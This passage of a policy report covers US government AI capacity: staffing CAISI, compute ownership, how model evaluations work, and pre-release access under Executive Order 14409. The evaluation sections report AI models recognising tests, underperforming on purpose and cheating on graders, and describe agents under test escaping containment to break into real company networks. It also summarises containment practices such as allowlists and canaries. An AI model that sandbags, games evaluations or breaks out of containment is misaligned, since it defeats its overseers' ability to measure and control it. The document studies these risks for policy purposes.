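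Britain has done better with a smaller pool of people. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget ratio at about eight to one.

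Besides pay, the institute promises recruits large computing resources, priority access to the best models and a structure that works like a start-up inside government. Some researchers will accept a lower salary to examine several companies' models before release, which no single laboratory can offer. Evaluation and access need staff, and a government that has computing power and early access will attract staff more easily.

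### Is talent useful in every future?

Sarma and colleagues' claim that government expertise is robust holds up well for general software and security engineers. If AI progress stalled, the government would still need to replace the housing department's old systems and defend federal networks. A specialist in testing frontier models would have less to do, but agencies would still be buying AI and would need someone who could tell good products from bad ones. The extra cost would be the premium the government had paid for rare skills, which is small by the standards of defence budgets.

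Skilled staff could do damage in at least one future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota worry about a faction that uses advanced AI to take power, and competent engineers inside government would be as valuable to that faction as to anyone else. This risk is a reason to put technical staff under legal limits and outside scrutiny rather than to do without them. It also means that hiring them is a low-regret measure, but not strictly a no-regret one.

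A more practical objection is that the laboratories will probably hire the staff away, though the two-year terms allow for this. Turnover does less harm in AI than in most fields, because knowledge of how to test models goes out of date so quickly that a steady supply of newcomers has advantages. Kratsios seems to accept this when he talks of "tours of duty". But when staff leave, a government loses knowledge of whom to call in each company, which tests gave misleading results last time, and what a developer promised and didn't deliver. A permanent core of perhaps a dozen people could retain most of this, but the current programmes don't build one.

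The objection that secondees have conflicts of interest is harder to answer. Tech Force had 37 partner companies in June 2026, and MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The companies nominate the employees they lend. The first secondee was due to work at OPM, where a conflict of interest matters less. But if an OpenAI employee joined a team that tests xAI's models, or OpenAI's own, rivals of either company would have little reason to trust the results. Agencies could keep secondees away from tests and contracts that affect their employers. That would protect the results but also keep secondees from much of the work they understand best.

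Hiring people who have already left a laboratory avoids some of this, since they no longer depend on the company for a salary. Yet in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. That same spring, Tech Force was arranging for current employees of other technology companies to join the government while keeping their shares. Nearly everyone with experience of frontier AI has worked for one of a handful of companies, and they have good reason to stay in their jobs if the government might remove them within days because of a past employer.

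Burns's case also bears on the claim that expertise without authority changes little. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. When the White House set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out. CAISI's testers presumably kept their expertise, but these decisions left them fewer ways to use it.

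By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute the center's findings. Others argued that the move could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an adviser in the White House has more influence than one at the Commerce Department but is also easier to pressure.

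Reports that recommend technical staff should specify not just how many people to hire, but which decisions must wait for the specialists' advice, who can overrule it, and whether Congress or the public will be told when someone does. CNAS comes closest. It recommends that CAISI take the lead on AI risks and that a working group under the White House report regularly to Congress. Most of the others recommend adding expertise without specifying what officials should do with it.

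## Computing power under government control

Government engineers who test AI systems need chips to run them on, and four of the six texts compared earlier recommend providing compute as well as staff. Compute here can mean machines for testing companies' models, machines for university researchers, supercomputers at national laboratories for science and nuclear weapons work, or classified data centres where soldiers and intelligence officers can run commercial models on secret data.

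### Who would own, run and use the machines

An evaluation agency such as CAISI could own the machines its staff use to test models, or rent them from a cloud company. Some tests need hardware that the tester is allowed to break. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out IFP's 23 measures, including shared test clusters where engineers could tamper with AI chips and even break them. They would be developing ways for one country or company to check what another is doing in its data centres. Cloud companies are unlikely to rent out chips on those terms, so Fist and colleagues want AI companies and cloud providers to donate them.

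Academic researchers can use computers owned by almost anyone. In the United States, companies, agencies and universities offer computing time to researchers through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation leads. The National Security Commission on AI proposed such a resource in 2021.

The Department of Energy (DOE) keeps its supercomputers at national laboratories, whose staff run them for scientists and weapons designers. Lynx, a 952-node cluster at Lawrence Livermore, went into service in June 2026 for the nuclear weapons simulation programme, according to Jamison (2026), in *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*. (A node is one server within a larger machine.)

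Classified data centres would mostly run models that companies have already trained. In arguing for a military pilot cluster, IFP says that existing classified data centres are built primarily for confidentiality and don't need the performance and scale of AI clusters, while commercial AI data centres are built for performance and scale ahead of confidentiality. In early 2025, IFP knew of no AI training centre that met the SL-4 security standard.

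| Purpose | Owner | Operator | Users | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | An evaluation agency, a consortium or a cloud company | The agency or a contractor | Evaluators and hardware engineers | From one rented server to a cluster costing tens of millions of dollars |
| Academic research | Universities, agencies and companies | The owners, with NSF coordinating | Researchers and students | Hundreds of projects sharing many machines |
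| Laboratory science and weapons work | DOE, increasingly with private investors | National laboratories | Scientists, weapons designers and some paying companies | Thousands of chips now, 100,000 planned |
| Running commercial models on secret data | The Defense Department, an intelligence agency or a contractor | The owner | Military and intelligence staff | A few racks for one office, far more for a whole service |

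The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), deals with most of these needs separately. It calls for companies to supply researchers with computing through NAIRR, for military and intelligence agencies to adopt classified computing, and for the Defense Department to secure priority access to commercial computing in an emergency. The think-tank reports distinguish these needs less carefully. SCSP (2024), a national-security think tank, asked for $32 billion for AI research and listed compute and energy as requirements for future AI. Mitre's request points to classified data centres, while the Canadian one points to computing for ordinary workers and firms. The reports all support government compute but may disagree on what the government should fund.

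### What a test costs, and what a frontier model costs

Testing AI models is cheap compared with training them. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a test on 68 open mathematics problems, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. The test would have cost $20,400 if every problem had used its full dollar allowance. A government could run a test of that size ten times on each of ten models for about $2 million, plus the salaries of the people who design the test and read the answers.

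Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, about 5,000 times Epoch's limit. Newer frontier models have almost certainly cost more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, enough to pay for about 35 million runs like Epoch's. A government needs only a tiny fraction of the companies' computing power to find out what the best models can do, but to train a rival model it has to compete with the companies for chips and electricity.

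The $20,400 is for using models that somebody else trained, so it is close to the minimum. An agency that wants to run a developer's weights on its own hardware will pay much more. Fist and colleagues put a single state-of-the-art server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for developing verification devices at perhaps tens of millions. IFP estimates that CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, including part of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Five racks would use up all of that, leaving nothing for staff. IFP budgets $26 million a year for a more limited CAISI, including staff and compute.

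Zelikow and colleagues want evaluators to build dangerous models, which would take even more computing power because evaluators would have to train models as well as test them. Depending on how ambitious those models were, the computing power needed could range from enough to make modest changes to an existing model to roughly as much as it takes to train a frontier model.

### What the United States has in late 2026

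#### The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making the resource permanent. By NSF's count, NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private partners.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award for a centre to operate the permanent version of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with its counterpart in Texas. It will maintain a single portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the centre can't use the award to buy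 its own machines. The centre is inexpensive at $7 million a year, but how much computing researchers get will depend on what the suppliers choose to offer.

IFP proposes that NAIRR also host American open-weight models, free or at a subsidised price, for small companies and academics. This would help start-ups more than researchers who want to train models, and the two groups would compete for the same chips.

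#### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department leads it and is building a shared platform of data, computing and AI tools for the whole government. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says more than 15 agencies are taking part. The $5 billion covers research awards, datasets and facilities as well as computing. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expects to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the year after. One part of the platform, the American Science Cloud, is already in use, and a first funding round gave 342 organisations access to it, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies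 Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

The mission's first new supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It has more than 4,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026 and that a larger machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028. Both are part of a $1 billion deal between DOE and the chip maker AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

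Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to AI capacity. The Top500 list measures 64-bit arithmetic, which gives the high precision that physical simulations need, but AI models can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which the same chips process much faster. Lux has a peak of 317 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) for simulation and 20,000 petaflops for AI training, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it. Chip counts are a better way to compare it with commercial data centres. In early 2025, IFP estimated that the largest ones under construction would have about 100,000 GPUs, roughly 25 times as many as Lux.

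HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* describes the October 2025 announcement of two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. One, called Solstice, would have 100,000 GPUs, and the other 10,000. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory was asking companies how to finance a centre of 100,000 GPUs. The first phase needs at least $6 billion over 18 months, and Argonne expects most of the money to come from private investors. The public may therefore own little of the computer, even though it would be on federal land.

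The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 to set up several AI supercomputers, as FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reported in April. Both chambers have since rejected that request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November would allow about $467.8 million for all Genesis work across three DOE offices. For now, DOE is spending at the 2026 level under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting its impact.

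*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the White House sought new supercomputers for DOE while proposing to cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Because NSF leads NAIRR, the same administration can support government compute at the national laboratories while putting the universities' share at risk.

### Owning machines or renting them

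The best argument for government ownership of computing power is secrecy. Tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may contain classified information, and even the questions would reveal what a government fears. The largest cloud companies develop frontier models or own shares in companies that do, so a tester who rents from them has to trust a firm that has a stake in the result. Encryption reduces the problem for small jobs. IFP reported in 2025 that the latest Nvidia chips had security features that could protect data across a rack of servers, though not yet robustly across a large cluster.

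However, a government-controlled machine may not be secure enough for classified work. Lux has the same moderate security controls as Oak Ridge's older unclassified supercomputer, and OLCF still has to add the protections required for data under US arms-export rules. AMD and outside customers also use Lux. An agency would need a separate machine for classified tests.

Owning computers also gives testers only limited independence from the companies. If a developer keeps its model's weights on its own servers, testers have to send their questions there, whoever owns the testers' computers. Owning hardware helps once the developer gives them a copy of the model. Public programmes also rely on the industry for machines. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission in computing time, access to models and other contributions, and NAIRR's researchers depend on many of the same firms.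 Researchers whose findings embarrass a donor might reasonably worry about how much computing time they will get the next year.

Contracts can meet much of a government's need for guaranteed computing power in a crisis without the government owning the machines. The AI Action Plan proposes that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority use of their machines in a national emergency. Such agreements should work in a war if the companies' data centres keep running. They would work badly in the crisis that RAND set in Los Angeles, where players considered isolating data centres that rogue AI might have compromised. Priority access is no use when a data centre is offline, so a government has some reason to keep a small, separate cluster of its own.

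The size of that cluster matters because chips become outdated even when idle. For simulation, this happens fairly slowly. Frontier, which Oak Ridge brought into service in 2022, still ranked third in the world on the November 2026 Top500 list. AI hardware becomes outdated sooner, and companies will probably have moved on to newer chips by the time Discovery arrives in 2028, three years after its announcement. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* advises DOE to be selective about which parts of the platform it develops itself.

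Selling time on Lux keeps it from standing idle. OLCF reserves half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission and leaves the rest to AMD and paying customers. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, about a tenth of what Lux produces in that time. This is a sensible way to share the cost, but it leaves less spare capacity for an emergency. Unless the contracts let DOE interrupt its customers, the government can count on only half of the machine.

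Renting computing power is good enough for most testing. An agency should own only what it needs for classified work, for experiments that may destroy hardware, and for emergencies when commercial data centres are unavailable. The case for ownership is strongest in weapons design, where the data are secret, the work is steady and older machines stay useful for years.

### Which futures justify which machines

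A small test cluster is the easiest of these investments to defend. If AI progress stalled, CAISI would have lost several million dollars and be left with some ageing racks, but agencies would still need to test the products they buy. The cluster would be most useful if progress were fast. This argument holds only if testing costs roughly as much as Epoch's run or a few racks. If evaluators had to train dangerous models of their own, the loss from a stall would be far larger.

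Academic computing is most valuable if progress is slow, because the next advance might then come from an idea that the companies have ignored. If AGI arrives before 2030, the five-year award for NAIRR's operations centre will still be running, and most of the researchers it trains will have had little time to influence events.

The laboratories' supercomputers will be useful in almost any future, since governments will want to simulate weapons, materials and reactors whatever happens to AI. A centre of 100,000 GPUs is riskier because its investors would lose heavily if demand for AI collapsed, and DOE might come under pressure to rescue them.

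The centre could also do harm if China and the United States come close to a race. As part of the Genesis Mission, DOE and the Defense Department plan to use AI to speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. Chinese analysts who saw a laboratory in the same programme install 100,000 GPUs could easily conclude that a state-led AGI project had begun. Publishing the centre's purpose and a list of its users would help a little, though a suspicious rival might not believe them.

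Classified data centres are most useful if commercial models become essential to intelligence work and valuable enough to steal. They would be less urgent if openly available models caught up, although the secret data would still need protection. They would be most dangerous if a faction used advanced AI to take power, because neither the company that made the model nor the public could see how officials were using it. Before the first one opens, Congress should decide who outside the chain of command may inspect its records.

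## Government capacity to evaluate models

Governments need AI engineers and test servers mainly to evaluate models. The reports describe evaluation more precisely than any other measure. But an evaluation has several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make a dangerous model look safe.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Testers begin with a specific threat, because a claim like "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether a model with access to a company's network can take over the whole network without human help. Its staff can build a test for that question, but the test leaves out other dangers, such as a model that writes convincing emails to trick employees into revealing their passwords.

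The testers then write tasks that stand in for the threat. A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time by having the model break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to combine many skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

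The next step, elicitation, is to draw out everything the model can do. Because a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, testers try different prompts, give the model software for running commands and let it work for longer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide the models' abilities. AISI measures a model's working time in tokens, the fragments of text the model reads and writes. The performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

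Someone also has to decide which score calls for action. If a model completes a simulated attack once in ten attempts, a bank might be alarmed, while the developer might point to the 90 per cent failure rate. The threshold is best set before the test, when nobody knows which company it will inconvenience. According to Defense One (2026), the US government uses classified tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other offices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that officials keep the final decision.

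Finally, the testers report their findings to people who can act on them. A developer can strengthen a model's safeguards or delay its release, companies can repair weaknesses in their networks, and a government can restrict who uses the model.

### What only a state can add

The case for a government team is strongest where the correct answers are secret. If a model describes part of a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the real design can judge whether the description would work, and a government can't give that design to the company that made the model. Much evaluation work doesn't need a government. For example, The Last Ones imitates an ordinary corporate network, so a private laboratory could have built it.

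Governments also know their own networks. A defence ministry may want to know whether a model could breach a particular command system. To test this realistically, its engineers would have to copy the system, weaknesses included, and the copy would be very useful to a foreign spy.

Intelligence agencies can contribute what they know about foreign models to evaluations. The evaluators IFP proposed would study research findings and details of foreign chips as well as the models themselves. A private tester, by contrast, usually has to wait until a Chinese company releases its model.

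Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The point about clearances is stronger, because donors or companies could pay for more private testing, but only the government can grant security clearances.

### The main bodies in late 2026

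CAISI is responsible for only part of the work that requires a government. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For classified work, it can call on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

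By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to take part, but CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. FedScoop reports that a House bill would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise spending on CAISI from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs about three times that larger amount.

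NSA's AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, has a different job. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the centre's aim as the secure use of AI in national security systems and by defence contractors. The centre can draw on NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, which CAISI's staff would struggle to match.

AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer, it appears to have more influence across the British government than CAISI has in Washington. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

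| Body | Main work | Staff | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified tests of American and foreign models | Less than a third of AISI's number | None over developers, who take part voluntarily |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Security of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors | NSA gives no figure on the centre's website | NSA's director decides which models meet the hacking threshold but can't license them |
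| AISI | Tests of frontier models, with findings for the British government | More than 100 technical staff | None over developers |

### What the tests have found

AISI has published the most detailed results. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts. In the same round of tests, it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

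The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

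Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes versus six would occur by chance more than a third of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by the time an expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both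 trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether progress had permanently sped up.

These results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended networks, because AISI's ranges had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Many organisations run such networks, though, and they had good reason to act on the findings.

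### Where evaluation falls short

#### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

A capable model may recognise that it is being tested, because a simulated network often has no employees logging in and none of the clutter of a real office. If it then behaves better than usual, testers will learn little about its behaviour in ordinary use. It might also do badly on purpose, leading testers to underestimate its abilities. Failures and good behaviour are therefore much harder to interpret than successes, since a model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it has the skills, whether or not it recognised the test.

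Cheating can inflate scores, for example when an agent finds the answer file or exploits a fault in the software that marks its work. CAISI has published a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has also begun to grade models on exclusive test data. This guards against leaked questions, but it won't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

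#### Task sets that models outgrow

By May 2026, AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks was close to useless for comparing the best models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. AISI keeps the limit for most comparisons because success rates without it are too high for the calculation to work. The limit allows models to be compared, but results under it understate what they can do.

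Harder tests take time and money to build. To measure how long people take on a week-long task, AISI has to pay an expert, and preferably more than one, to spend a week on it. It had timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It is now building ranges with active defences, which should stay useful for longer and give a better idea of what would happen in a real attack. Even a government that pays for a good set of tests will soon need another.

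#### Results that bind nobody

Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the administration's export controls took it offline in 2026. But the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Gottheimer's bill, which he introduced in November with Representative Mike Lawler, would generally require developers to carry out NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

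Publishing test results can give them some effect without a new law. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set standards. Buyers can use the crash data even if the standards don't change. CAISI's testers lost this option when the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, defends publication, arguing that open findings help future researchers, and praises CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

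Developers sometimes use evaluators' findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but AISI's record suggests that evaluators without legal powers can influence a company if they find faults that its own staff missed.

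### When a test reaches real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems outside their test environments and broke into other companies' networks. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities only weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

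The incidents weaken the claim that evaluation is harmless in every future. To find out how well a model can hack, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and encourage it to keep trying. If the model then escapes the test environment, it is more dangerous than the version the public would have used. Better elicitation makes the results more accurate but also makes an escape more damaging. A government that runs such tests takes on the same risk as a company, and the risk would be greater if it deliberately built dangerous models, as Zelikow and colleagues propose.

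The US government replied in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The paper sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices mainly address cases in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it as a different kind of incident.

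Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need, allow network connections only to an approved list, and restrict communication among agents. Where possible, they should use computing infrastructure only once. The agencies advise them to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators can also plant canaries, which are hidden markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, check that every layer of containment works before restarting the agents, and tell CAISI and NSA what happened.

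National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents. The advice is sensible, but companies can ignore it. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was already seeking to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill before Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

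Tighter containment makes a test less realistic, because the network has no outside connections. The model is more likely to recognise that it is being tested, and it may never use some of its abilities. Testers could reduce the problem by building convincing copies of outside services, though these would make each test more expensive. For the most dangerous abilities, testers should probably accept a less accurate result rather than connect the model to the internet.

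The value and risks of evaluation depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress stalls, testers will know their models well, containment will be fairly easy, and the main loss will be the money spent. If progress is fast, evaluation will be both most useful and most dangerous. Officials might also treat a passed test as proof of safety and allow a release they would otherwise have questioned. Evaluation still looks like a low-regret measure, though not a no-regret one, provided that governments fund containment as well as testing and keep investigating models that score low.

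### Support from the companies

OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint also recommends stronger public evaluation. According to the Associated Press, by August the company had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company would be unlikely to ask for this if it expected CAISI's tests to seriously harm it, and OpenAI's engineers are well placed to judge whether government testers are competent. OpenAI's interests also differ from a think tank's, so its support is some evidence that the idea appeals to people other than professional policy analysts.

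A developer can benefit from better government testing even if the tests don't prevent disasters. It gets expert help in finding faults, and it can point to the government's involvement when customers or legislators worry about safety. The same tests would also apply to its rivals. A developer's support would be more convincing if the tests could delay its most profitable model, because the company would then have something to lose.

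## Government access to models before release

A company's support for government testing does little good if the testers get the model only at public release. American law doesn't require developers to provide models before then, so the government relies on agreements with them. The terms a company will accept depend on what officials want to do with the model.

### Testing, repairing defences and using the model first

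A government may want early access to a model to test it for dangers, repair defences before attackers have the same tool, or use the model before anyone else can. Each aim requires giving different people access for a different length of time.

Most of the reports that recommend early access, including those by Zelikow and colleagues, IFP and CNAS, recommend it for testing. This requires a small team and perhaps a few weeks.

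Repairing defences involves many more people than testing a model. If a test confirms that a model can find flaws in the software hospitals run, someone still has to fix the software, and every hospital has to install the fix. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of partners who could use it to secure important software. On 2 June it announced it was expanding the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

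President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day, and much of it concerns fixing security weaknesses. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches.

The chance to use a model before others do appeals most to military and intelligence agencies. Mitre recommends that military cyber operators work with the best models, which doesn't require access before release, though early access would help. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

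The government's early use of models can conflict with fixing software flaws, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits from unfixed flaws, while a hospital needs the same flaws fixed. The NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects American national security systems. The order gives the NSA's director the main decision about which models the government should see early.

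### From voluntary agreements to an executive order

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't provide for public reporting of the tests. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements with CAISI.

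The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, backed Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's suggestion that laboratories share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. CAISI could then warn the rest of the government through existing channels, without a new law. The institute feared that even a well-meant formal checkpoint would become a political tool for a later administration.

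Mythos led the White House to go further, but officials disagreed about how far. Trump put off an executive order signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to impede the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The order he later signed gives the government up to 30 days with a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*, instead of the 90 days in the draft he rejected. Mondaq calls the cut the most significant change in the final version and a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

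Developers would care whether a model is held back for 90 days or 30. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete grows by roughly 55 per cent in 90 days and 16 per cent in 30. A company that held back a model for 90 days could easily lose its lead, while a 30-day delay would be a smaller handicap. But the 30-day compromise suits testing much better than repair, because a month is very little time to fix a country's software.

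### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 starts with a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of standard tests with a threshold score. The tests cover only advanced cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the defence department. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still developing the model.

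The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model before the public does. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

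The government and the developer choose the partners together. The order gives the purpose as promoting secure innovation and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for choosing partners. It requires protection for the developer's secrets, including rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property.

Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept review periods and partner lists even if these are legally optional.

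### The unpublished framework

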